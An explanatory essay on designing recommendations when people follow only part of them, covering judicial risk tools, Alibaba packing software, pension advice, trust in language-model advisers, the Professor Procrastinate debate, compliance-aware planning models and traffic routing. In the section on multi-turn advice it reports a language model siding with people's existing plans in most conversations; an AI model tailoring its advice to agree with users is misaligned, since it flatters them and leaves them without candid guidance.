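When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. As with the merchants, some people knew or noticed something the software missed. But most judges who overrode it evidently did not, so a person's willingness to override is little evidence that they are right.

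### Why people override

Private knowledge explains the merchants' success with new products. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite another example from earlier research, in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Software there recommended a box size for each order but did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box.

People may also have different aims from the planner, so they can follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges had the same information, but releasing someone dangerous had temporarily become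 a greater political risk. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision.

Sometimes the recommended action is more work. Researchers suspect that some Alibaba workers chose larger boxes than the software recommended because packing them took less effort. Other research in the review found that doctors reordered their tasks to group similar ones, which saves effort on switching but may slow them down in the long run.

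Habit is harder to identify. Choi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people tend to keep the pension arrangement they started with. Habit may explain some of the 19% in their own experiment who changed nothing, but some of those people may have considered the advice and rejected it.

People may also stop trusting an algorithm after they see it make mistakes. This is reasonable if they see a fair sample of its results, but often they don't. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor, advised by an algorithm, decides whether to take a biopsy. The doctor finds out whether the algorithm was right only if a biopsy is done. Even a rational doctor can therefore overrule the algorithm indefinitely without learning how good it is.

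Finally, people give their own opinions too much weight. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, while other participants moved 26%. Participants reported these beliefs after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice. People also overweight their own opinions when the adviser is human, and low compliance is not specific to machine advice either. The World Health Organization estimates that patients with chronic illnesses follow only about half of their long-term treatment.

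The clinic could look for signs of each cause in its own records:

| Possible cause of refusing an evening slot | What the clinic would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Patients who refuse turn up in the morning more often than the model forecast |
| Different aims | Refusals are most common when the suggested time suits the clinic better than the patient |
| Effort | Refusals rise when accepting takes an extra step, such as a second phone call |
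| Habit | New patients accept more often than similar patients who have come in the morning for years |
| Distrust after errors | Refusals rise among patients whose last suggested slot went badly |
| Overweighting one's own view | Patients who are sure they will come in the morning refuse more often, but miss just as many appointments as other morning patients |

Several causes may operate at once, and some of these signs have other explanations; for instance, new patients may be younger. Trying to tell the causes apart is still useful because they call for different responses. Refusals based on private knowledge, for example, may be worth keeping.

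### Aversion, appreciation and language models

Researchers have long disagreed about whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people prefer human judgement even when an algorithm performs better, especially once they have seen the algorithm make a mistake. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

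The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. A person can prefer an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's, prefer their own to both, and lose faith in the algorithm after seeing it make an obvious mistake. A claim that people trust algorithms is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the algorithm is compared with and what people have seen of its results.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction. The researchers gave people hard two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then had them discuss five of the questions with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. The fifth tested how much people still relied on it. When participants learned the right answer after each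 conversation, they went along with the previously reliable model 67% of the time and with the consistently wrong one only 21% of the time. When they did not learn the answers, the two models were about equally persuasive, and the consistently wrong one persuaded people 48% of the time.

So people lose trust after errors only if they find out about them. Trust also started high and fell with bad experience, rather than growing with good experience. In the experiment that included human advisers, people followed the language model's advice 83% of the time and the human's 65%. A patient soon discovers that an evening appointment was inconvenient, but someone who follows career advice may never learn whether other advice would have been better. In such cases, high compliance is poor evidence that the advice is good. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports a similar danger in an investment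 experiment with real payments, where a chatbot's advice helped people when it was correct and strongly misled them when it was biased.

What people think of an adviser doesn't reliably predict what they will do. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but that language models persuaded them just as much in everyday moral dilemmas. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or nobody. They rated the language model as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person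 and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The advice may have had so little effect because the language model usually supported what people already planned to do. It did so in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the £97 prize, it gave the whole amount to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' average. If an adviser adapts its recommendations to people's existing plans, they will usually agree with it, but there is little compliance to measure because they already planned to do what it recommends.

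A planner can't derive a compliance rate from findings of aversion or appreciation. The pension savers and the sepsis physicians gave considerable weight to their own judgement, while most people in the British trial reported doing what a chatbot had suggested. These studies differ in the task, the kind of advice and how the researchers measured compliance, so a planner can't apply the rate from one setting to another.

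Compliance may also change as people get used to a system. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants' views of its competence and usefulness changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. If a clinic measured compliance only in the first week, its figure might therefore soon be out of date.

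To keep the figure current, the clinic can give no suggestion to a small random share of callers. If it has 2,000 callers a month and leaves out one in ten, those 200 callers are enough to estimate what share of patients would choose an evening anyway, to within about six percentage points. It should also record which slot, if any, people take when they turn a suggestion down, since the expected cost that Ma and colleagues define depends on this. A patient who refuses an evening and books a morning costs the clinic much less than one who hangs up without booking.

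## Choosing a plan when only part of it will be followed

A planner with a known compliance rate still has to choose between recommending the best course of action, which many people will not take, and a more modest one that they are likely to follow. Moral philosophers have argued about a version of this choice since the 1970s, and operations researchers have more recently formulated it mathematically.

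### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Smith introduced the standard example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made a version of it famous in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a graduate student who is about to give a job talk asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on the paper. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but writes nothing, the student will get no offer. She is able to write the comments, but she would not write them if she agreed to.

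Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. Both sides accept that she can write the comments and that she won't. They disagree about whether she may treat her future failure as a fact when she works out what she ought to do now.

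The main objection to possibilism is that acting on it can lead to the worst outcome. If the professor agrees, as possibilism requires, the student ends up with nothing. Possibilism would still require her to agree if the student's life were at stake. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the comments, and also a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write them.

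Actualism seems to let people escape obligations by being unreliable. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, yet actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today. Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, soften this by tying each obligation to a set of options. Among his options over both days, the murderer ought to kill nobody, but among today's options alone, he ought to kill one person. This requires them to reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

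Philosophers disagree less about what an adviser should say. Even possibilists can accept that a colleague who knows the professor well should tell her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, compares her to a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. On this view, good advice depends on the effects of giving it, and it can differ from what the other person ought to do. A planner is in the adviser's position because it can only recommend.

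Feldman's adviser gets a good result by saying something false, and people who discovered a planner doing this would have good reason to stop listening. The professor's colleague could instead give honest advice: "agree if you will write the comments this week, and otherwise decline". This also protects against the colleague wrongly predicting what the professor will do, since she may know that she has a free afternoon.

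A planner can only estimate how likely someone is to follow through. Suppose a first-rate offer is worth 10, a second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0. If the professor would write the comments with probability $p$, agreeing is worth $10p$ on average, so the colleague should recommend it only if $p$ is above 60%. Actualism and possibilism, as usually stated, assume there is a definite fact about what she would do. *Probabilism* develops an alternative for people who think that a free choice requires an open future.

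Sometimes the professor can make sure today that she will write the comments. Philosophers called securitists think a person should choose among the options she can now make sure of. If setting aside an afternoon would lead her to write the comments, then agreeing and writing them is such an option, and on this view she ought to take it. She doesn't have that option if no plan she makes today would get the comments written. A colleague could therefore ask her to choose the afternoon before she answers the student.

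Travis Timmerman describes a hybrid view with a practical "ought" that takes people's shortcomings into account. In this practical sense, someone sometimes ought to do a wrong act now to prevent themselves from doing a worse one later, but the act is still wrong. A planner can do something similar by recording the best course next to the one it recommends, so that everyone can see how much non-compliance worsens the result.

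### Will not and cannot

People often reject an ambitious plan as infeasible when they mean only that others won't carry it out. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argues that if people will not meet a standard, this may count against their behaviour rather than the standard. In one example, Bill dumps his rubbish by the road because that is easier than disposing of it properly, and he lacks the willpower to stop. His weakness doesn't make the dumping acceptable, and Estlund thinks it wouldn't even if everyone shared it.

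The argument depends on a distinction between being unable to do something and being unable to bring oneself to do it. David Wiens challenged that step, and Estlund (2015) defends it in *Reply to Wiens*. *The Relevance of Human Nature* (2015) argues that Estlund's objection fails, but that the way it fails gives him a different defence of his position.

Estlund accepts that advice may have to allow for failure. If justice requires a society to build certain institutions and comply with them, but people will not comply, then the society arguably ought not to build them. Estlund's *Precis of Utopophobia* adds that the requirement not to build depends on people's failure to comply, while the requirement to build and comply does not. Similarly, the professor has a duty to decline only because she will not write, but she has a duty to accept and write whatever she does. A planner that settles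 for a modest plan should therefore return to the ambitious one if people become willing to follow it.

Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule out an outcome. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions or culture, make it less likely, and people can sometimes change them. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith compare the feasibility of outcomes by how likely people are to bring them about if they try. By this measure, a plan is not less feasible just because people are unwilling to try it.

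A compliance rate combines unwillingness and inability. If a hospital recommends a daily walk and 40% of patients follow the advice, perhaps half of the patients tried and 80% of those kept going, or perhaps 80% tried and half of those kept going. In the first case, the hospital needs to persuade more people to start. In the second, it needs to help more of those who start to keep going.

### Mixing the plan with old habits

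The planner still has to choose a recommendation for the people it has now. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe their effective behaviour as

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommended policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline behaviour and $\theta$ is the compliance rate. In every state, people take the recommended action with probability $\theta$ and do what they usually do otherwise. Instead of the ordinary plan, which would be best if everyone followed it, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet look for the $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ that gives $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ the highest return.

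Their example has five states. They suggest that State 2 could be a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing, and the other labels here extend that idea.

| State | Reward per period | Doctor's habit | Recommended plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | 0 | Go to 3 | Go to 2 |
| 2. New treatment | 0.1 | Go to 5 | Go to 4 |
| 3. Familiar treatment | 0 | Go to 4 | Go to 5 |
| 4. Recovery | 1 | Stay | Stay |
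| 5. No recovery | 0 | Stay | Stay |

The discount factor is 0.5, so each period counts half as much as the one before. Without advice, the patient gets the familiar treatment and then recovers. The rewards from recovery start after two periods and are worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + ... = 0.5. If the doctor follows the whole plan, the patient recovers just as quickly and the new treatment adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so full compliance is worth 0.55.

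Suppose the doctor follows each recommendation with a probability of 80%. Then 80% of patients get the new treatment, but in a fifth of those cases the doctor then falls back on habit, which is wrong for this treatment, so 16% of all patients don't recover. The other 20% start on the familiar treatment. The doctor's habit would work well here, but four times out of five the doctor follows the plan's bad advice instead, so another 16% of all patients don't recover. That leaves 68% who recover, and the return is 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.38, much worse than with no advice.

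For any compliance rate, the return is

$$R(\theta)=0.5+\theta\,(\theta-0.95).$$

The plan beats no advice only if the compliance rate is above 95%. The return is lowest, at about 0.27, when the rate is 47.5%. The main danger is that the plan leads people into a situation where their habits work badly. The doctor's habits did no harm before the plan, because the doctor never used the new treatment.

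The advice for State 3 is a separate mistake. A planner that assumes full compliance expects nobody to reach State 3, so its advice there makes no difference to the return it calculates. If the plan instead tells the doctor to go from State 3 to recovery, the return becomes

$$R(\theta)=0.5+0.5\,\theta\,(\theta-0.9).$$

At 80% compliance this is 0.46, and the break-even compliance rate falls from 95% for the plan in the table to 90% for the best recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give both thresholds. At 92% compliance, the plan in the table does worse than no advice, while the best recommendation does better. A planner should therefore check the advice it gives for situations that people would avoid by following the plan, since people who don't comply will end up in them.

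### Finding a better recommendation

The best plan for a given compliance rate is no harder to find than an ordinary one. For each state $s$, the planner solves

$$v(s)=\max_a\big\{\theta\,q(s,a)+(1-\theta)\,q_{\text{base}}(s)\big\}.$$

Here $v(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, $q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there, including everything that follows, and $q_{\text{base}}(s)$ is the value of doing what people usually do. The planner replaces every action with a mixture of following the recommendation and refusing it. At 80% compliance, "recommend the new treatment" becomes an action that leads to State 2 with 80% probability and to State 3 otherwise. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve.

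In the example, the planner can work backwards from recovery, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2. The familiar treatment leads to recovery one period later, which halves the value to 1. The new treatment is worth 0.1 now, plus 1 if the doctor follows the next recommendation, so its expected value is $0.1+\theta$, where $\theta$ is the compliance rate. This exceeds 1 only when the compliance rate is above 90%. Below that, the planner should recommend the familiar treatment, which the doctor would have chosen anyway.

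For larger problems, the planner can set every value to zero and then apply the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, so with a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce it at least a thousandfold.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring compliance can be arbitrarily large at any compliance rate above zero and below 100%. Suppose the discount factor in the example rises to 0.99, which gives the distant future much more weight. The baseline return, with no advice, is then about 98.0, and full compliance adds only 0.1. At 80% compliance, the original plan returns 66.7, and it would need 99.95% compliance to match the baseline. The loss keeps growing as the discount factor approaches 1, because failing to recover forfeits more and more future rewards. As a share of the baseline return, however, the loss in this example never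 exceeds 32% at 80% compliance.

A plan that takes partial compliance into account can't do worse than no advice, because the planner can always recommend what people already do. Its return also never falls as compliance rises, because a planner with 80% compliance can match the results of one with 60% by recommending people's usual action a quarter of the time.

The best recommendation changes in steps as the compliance rate changes. In the example, it changes only at 90%, so knowing that the rate is between 60% and 85% is enough to choose a recommendation. The ordinary plan is always best when compliance is close enough to full, but how close it must be depends on the problem and on people's habits. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculated this for two simulated problems, one about when to repair a machine and one about how much of a drug to give a patient.

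| Problem | Baseline behaviour | Ordinary plan is best from a compliance rate of | Largest loss from using the ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repair | 88% | 13.34% |
| Patient | Always a low dose | 82% | 6.52% |
| Patient | Always a medium dose | 51% | 0.97% |
| Patient | Always a high dose | 20% | Close to 0% |

Each loss is a percentage of the return from the best plan for the same compliance rate. The ordinary plan for the patient recommends low doses in the two healthiest states and high doses in the three sickest. A doctor who falls back on a low dose when the patient is very ill does far more harm than one who falls back on a high dose. So choosing a plan requires knowing what people do when they don't comply, as well as how often they comply. These problems are simplified, and we can infer little about any real hospital from the percentages, but a planner could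 run the same check on its own plan before anyone uses it.

If the planner knows only a range for the compliance rate, it can get the best guaranteed result by planning for the lowest rate. In the five-state example, suppose the rate is between 85% and 95%. Planning for 85% means recommending the usual treatment, which is worth 0.5 for certain. The corrected plan would be worth 0.479 at 85% and 0.524 at 95%. Recommending the usual treatment therefore avoids a possible loss of 0.021 but gives up a possible gain of 0.024. A planner that thought the higher rates much more likely might reasonably choose the corrected plan instead.

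The cautious plan also protects against people who choose when to comply. It gives the best guaranteed result even if they refuse at the worst moments, provided that their chance of following a recommendation is at least the assumed minimum in every state, not just on average. If doctors follow 90% of routine recommendations and 40% of those for critically ill patients, the minimum is 40%. The method also allows a separate rate for each state, and the planner can do better by using one.

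### When following half the plan is better

Partial compliance can also beat both the plan and the baseline. Change the five-state example so that State 5 is an excellent outcome worth 2 per period instead of 0. The doctor's habit is now right for the new treatment, but the doctor never starts it. The plan is right about the familiar treatment but always recommends the new one, after which it leads only to the ordinary recovery. No advice is still worth 0.5 and full compliance 0.55. At 80% compliance, the return is

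$$0.5+0.05\times0.8+0.8\times0.2=0.70,$$

and at 50% it is 0.775. The excellent outcome happens only when the doctor follows one of the two recommendations and ignores the other.

This is possible only because neither the plan nor the baseline was optimal, since no mixture can beat an optimal policy. Starting the new treatment and then going to State 5 would be worth 1.05. Better results among people who partly follow a plan are therefore evidence that the plan needs work. The planner should find out which recommendations people ignored to their advantage and change those.

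### Who complies, and with what

The calculations so far assume that people decide afresh each time whether to follow a recommendation. Suppose instead that 80% of doctors always follow the original plan and 20% never do. Nobody mixes the plan with old habits, so the average return is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.54 instead of 0.38. The planner should then recommend the plan that works best when followed in full, whatever the compliance rate, because everyone who follows it follows all of it.

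With 80% compliance, a plan can therefore help or do serious harm. The planner can tell which only by tracking the same people over several recommendations. If everyone who followed the first recommendation also follows the second, the optimistic calculation applies. If only 80% of them do, the pessimistic one is closer. Real groups will usually be somewhere in between, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet do not have a general solution for random compliance that persists across recommendations.

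Compliance can also depend on what the planner recommends, since people are probably more willing to make small changes than large ones. If compliance were the same for every recommendation, and no decision affected later ones, the planner could recommend the best action, because people who follow 30% of recommendations would get 30% of the benefit. But suppose a doctor usually gives a low dose, a medium dose would improve the patient's health by 6 points, and a high dose would improve it by 10. If the doctor would accept the medium dose 70% of the time and the high dose 30% of the time, recommending the medium dose gains 4.2 points on average, compared with 3 for the high dose. As in the Professor Procrastinate problem, the planner should recommend the second-best action.

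The basic model also includes no penalty for making recommendations, but the invented clinic has to pay staff for every patient it invites, which is why its plan needed two thirds of patients to accept. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the planner stay silent and applies a fixed penalty to each piece of advice, mainly because constant advice annoys people who are driving or playing a game. The planner then gives advice only when advising now and continuing as well as possible afterwards is better than giving no more advice at all, by at least the size of the penalty. Raising the penalty step by step can identify the few situations in which advice matters most.

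The mixture also leaves out in-between responses, such as those of the pension savers and the sepsis doctors. A planner that has measured these responses can include them by replacing the mixture with the observed probability of each action after each recommendation.

Other patterns are harder to include. Suppose a doctor will change at most three habits, and the planner wants to know the worst outcome that any choice of three could produce. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even a close approximation to the answer can be too hard to compute when there are many states. They also expect the calculation to become intractable if trust changes with each recommendation. The model has a single decision-maker, so it doesn't cover people who compete for the same appointments.

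### Learning the rate while giving advice

A planner can start without knowing the compliance rate and estimate it as people respond. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) does this with a running average of how often people follow recommendations. If they have followed 7 of 10 and follow the next one, the estimate rises from 70% to 8/11, or about 73%. The planner uses this estimate in Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for every action in every state and adjusts it after each result, so it learns the effects of actions and the compliance rate at the same time. Faros and colleagues prove that the scores converge to the right values under certain conditions, and demonstrate the method on an inventory problem.

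They assume that the planner already knows the baseline and that people always have the same habit in a given state. Without these assumptions, the planner couldn't tell whether someone had followed the advice or their habit. Even with them, it has to leave out the occasions when the advice and the habit coincide. Otherwise, it will overestimate how often people follow advice and may choose a plan that needs more compliance than they will give.

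Chen and colleagues estimate a separate compliance rate for each combination of state and recommendation, and start by assuming that people will follow every recommendation. If the estimate for a recommendation is too high, the planner will try it, people will refuse, and the estimate will fall. If people do follow it, the planner has found a good plan. This works because higher compliance never makes the best achievable result worse. An optimistic estimate of compliance therefore also gives an optimistic estimate of what a plan could achieve, so the planner doesn't overlook good recommendations just because it has never tried them.

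A planner that uses this structure needs much less data. When only the compliance rates are unknown, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the number of rounds in which the planner uses a clearly inferior plan. For a task with $H$ steps, this limit is about $H$ times smaller than the limit for a comparable general-purpose method, so it is about 20 times smaller for a 20-step task. The difference in practice may be smaller.

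Chen and colleagues define the rate differently from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, counting everyone who takes the recommended action, including people who would have taken it anyway. At the clinic where 30% of patients already chose evenings and 65% did so after a suggestion, their figure would be 65%, while the compliance rate used here is 50%. Both figures give the same prediction when each is used in its own formula. But a planner that put 65% into Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's mixture would predict that 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.30, or about 76%, would choose evenings, instead of the correct 65%.

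Optimism is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and the planner will have many chances to correct them. In the five-state example, it would mean starting patients on the new treatment to find out whether doctors continue it, and some of those patients would not recover. Where errors are serious, the planner should begin with a low estimate of compliance and learn from safer recommendations. It may not need many observations. If doctors follow 80 of 100 informative recommendations, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the rate is probably below the 90% that the new treatment needs. Doctors may follow safer recommendations more often, though, so high compliance with those wouldn't show that they will follow riskier ones.

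Both methods also assume that the compliance rate stays the same. Suppose compliance drops to 50% after 1,000 observations at 80%. Another 100 observations would lower the running average only to 77%, while an average of the latest 100 would be about 50%. The shorter average is noisier, so a planner might use the long one to choose its plan and the short one as a warning that compliance has changed.

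### Bigger boxes at Alibaba

Alibaba tested this kind of adjustment in its warehouses. Its software recommended the box that wasted the least space, and workers lost time when they switched to a larger one. Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) developed an algorithm that predicted when workers would switch and changed the recommendation in advance. They tested it over two weeks in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, randomly assigning orders to the old or the new algorithm.

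In *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, Miller (2020) reports that the new algorithm recommended a larger box for orders likely to confuse workers, such as those with many items or unusual shapes. This could increase the cost of materials, but the savings from fewer delays were greater, and Miller reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. The larger box was the better choice given what workers would actually do, although the smaller one was still better for a worker who could pack it as the software intended.

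*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that workers departed from the old recommendations for 5.8% of packages. For the orders the new algorithm picked out, workers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time under the old recommendations and 23.8% under the new ones. Average packing time for these orders fell by 4.5%.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say that the algorithm targeted orders where the predicted chance of workers overruling the recommendation was above 50%. Workers switched boxes for 29.5% of these orders, which suggests that the predictions were too high. The predictions were still useful, because this rate was about five times the rate at which workers departed from recommendations in general. A planner can improve its recommendations with an inaccurate model of human behaviour if the model identifies the right cases to change.

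The fall in switching is weaker evidence of success than the fall in packing time, because a warehouse could eliminate almost all switching by recommending huge boxes for everything. Alibaba cares about packing time whatever the software recommends, although a full comparison would also count the extra cardboard and the space that larger boxes take up in delivery vans.

The new algorithm adjusted only for switches to larger boxes. Workers who knew that an item would fold could still use a smaller box than the one recommended.

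## Planning for many people whose choices affect one another

Every driver who refuses a detour slows the road for everyone else on it. A traffic planner therefore has to choose all its recommendations together, and whether a driver should follow theirs depends on what other drivers do. At Alibaba, by contrast, a worker who ignored the recommended box did not change which box was best for the next order.

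### Two roads

The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 about two roads between the same places. In the modern version, the wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of drivers uses it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so drivers who care only about their own time all choose it, and everyone's trip takes an hour.

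The average journey in minutes is

$$60\,(1-x)+60\,x\cdot x=45+60\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when half the drivers use each road. Those on the wide road still spend an hour, and those on the narrow road spend 30 minutes.

Suppose a planner picks half the drivers at random and asks them to take the wide road, and 60% of them comply. Then 30% of all drivers spend 60 minutes on the wide road, while the other 70% spend 42 minutes on the narrow one. The average is 47.4 minutes, so the plan still saves 12.6 of the possible 15 minutes. The loss is small because it depends on the square of the distance from the best split. At 90% compliance, the average would be 45.15 minutes.

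A planner that knows the compliance rate can do better still. If it asks five sixths of the drivers and 60% of those asked comply, half of all drivers end up on each road and the average is 45 minutes again. This works only if asking more people doesn't make each of them less willing to comply. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) proposes a similar approach for a whole road network, in which the planner learns how far drivers comply and bases its recommendations on that.

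Following the plan is against each driver's own interest. Drivers who comply spend 18 minutes longer on the road than those who don't, and the others get their 42-minute journey only because some people complied. The incentive to break the plan grows as compliance improves, and if everyone followed the original plan, each driver on the wide road could save 30 minutes by switching.

In this example, the more drivers refuse to detour, the more time another driver saves the others by detouring, and the less time that driver loses. When everyone is on the narrow road, the first driver to leave it loses no time and saves the others 60 minutes in total, a tiny amount each. Once 30% have left, the next driver loses 18 minutes and saves the others 42. At the best split, both figures are 30 minutes, so another detour brings no net saving.

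In other plans, each refusal gives others less reason to comply. Suppose an employer asks 40 people to share a coach to work, and the coach runs only if at least 30 sign up. If each person independently has an 80% chance of signing up, the coach has an 84% chance of running. If each person's chance is 70%, the coach's chance of running falls to 31%. A fall in compliance that would hardly matter on Pigou's roads makes this plan likely to fail, and people who expect it to fail have a reason not to sign up.

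### Advice that people want to follow

In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which a planner chooses a combination of recommendations, often at random, and tells each person only their own. Each person does best by following their recommendation, as long as everyone else follows theirs.

Suppose Ann and Ben approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Each can slow down or drive on. In the table, the first number is what the result is worth to Ann and the second is what it is worth to Ben.

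| | Ben slows down | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann slows down** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both slow down, they can squeeze past each other. That gives the highest total, but a planner can't simply recommend it, because each would gain by driving on while the other slowed down.

The planner can instead choose at random, with equal probability, between "both slow down", "only Ann drives on" and "only Ben drives on". If it tells Ann to drive on, she knows that it told Ben to slow down, so driving on gets her 7 instead of 6. If it tells her to slow down, it is equally likely to have told Ben to slow down or to drive on. Slowing down is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 to her on average, and driving on is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. So Ann does best by following either recommendation, and the same is true for Ben. Each gets 5 on average, compared with 4.5 from a traffic light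 that lets one of them through at random.

The planner could recommend that both drivers slow down up to half the time, which would raise the average to as much as 5.25. If it did so more often, a driver told to slow down would do better by driving on. The recommendations must also be private, because if Ann could see that Ben had been told to slow down, she would drive on whatever she had been told.

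In general, let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that the planner recommends $a$ to one person and $b$ to the others, and let $u(a,b)$ be what the result is worth to that person. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if

$$\sum_b p(a,b)\,\big[u(a,b)-u(a',b)\big]\ge 0$$

for every person, every recommendation $a$ and every alternative $a'$. These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so for a small problem a computer can quickly find the recommendations with the highest total value.

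This works only if the planner knows how much each person values each outcome. People must also know how the planner chooses, pick whatever is best for them on average, and expect the others to comply. Aumann showed in 1987 that people will behave as in a correlated equilibrium, even without a planner, if they start from the same beliefs and it is common knowledge that they are all rational in this sense. The evidence on compliance suggests that real people often do not meet these conditions.

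In the bridge example, suppose Ann believes that half of all drivers ignore the planner and always slow down. When the planner tells her to slow down, there is only a 25% chance that Ben will drive on, so driving on is worth 5.25 to her and slowing down is worth 5. If she believes instead that those drivers always drive on, she should slow down when the planner tells her to drive on, because slowing down is worth 4 and driving on is worth 3.5. Ann may therefore refuse good advice just because she expects Ben to refuse his, and her best choice depends on whether she expects him to slow down or drive on when he does.

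Pigou's drivers have no useful correlated equilibrium, because anyone the planner sends to the wide road would be quicker on the narrow one unless almost everyone else is already on it. To get half the drivers onto the wide road, the planner must rely on their goodwill or change their incentives, for instance with a toll on the narrow road that drivers consider as bad as 30 extra minutes of travel.

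### The same tip for everyone

Traffic reports usually give everybody the same information, which causes a different problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied a game with two identical roads in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Each road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes if everyone used it, so an even split gave 60 minutes. Six of the groups each had 20 people, who played 40 rounds and earned more for shorter journeys. Before each choice, they read which road had been less crowded the day before, with a warning that many drivers might switch to it.

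If everybody had followed this tip, they would all have spent 100 minutes on the same road. Instead, people chose the recommended road about 51% of the time, and the average journey took 61.8 minutes. Some people nearly always followed the tip, and others nearly always did the opposite. A planner who saw the 51% as a failure and persuaded more people to follow the tip would have made traffic worse.

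Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with language models, which behaved differently from people. In groups of 50 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, without its reasoning mode, the average journey took 64 minutes with the tip alone. When the researchers added the warning, about 96% of the agents took the same road and the average rose to 95 minutes, although any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Two models from other companies shifted in the same direction but much less. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. A planner that tested this message only on such agents would have wrongly predicted that people would cause a traffic jam.

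When people and agents shared the roads, the people learned to take the one the agents avoided. In groups of 5 people and 15 agents, journeys averaged 71 minutes overall, 43.5 for the people and 80.2 for the agents. As on Pigou's roads, the overall average does not show whose journeys are longer, so a planner should report the two groups separately.

### Directing part of the traffic

Some planners can choose routes rather than only recommend them, as a company can for its fleet of self-driving cars. In Stackelberg routing, a planner directs a share $\alpha$ of the traffic, and all other drivers then choose their own quickest routes. *Duality Approach to Bilevel Programs with a Convex Lower Level* (2016) explains that the planner allows for this response when picking the routes that minimise the average travel time. The method is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied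 markets in which one firm moves first.

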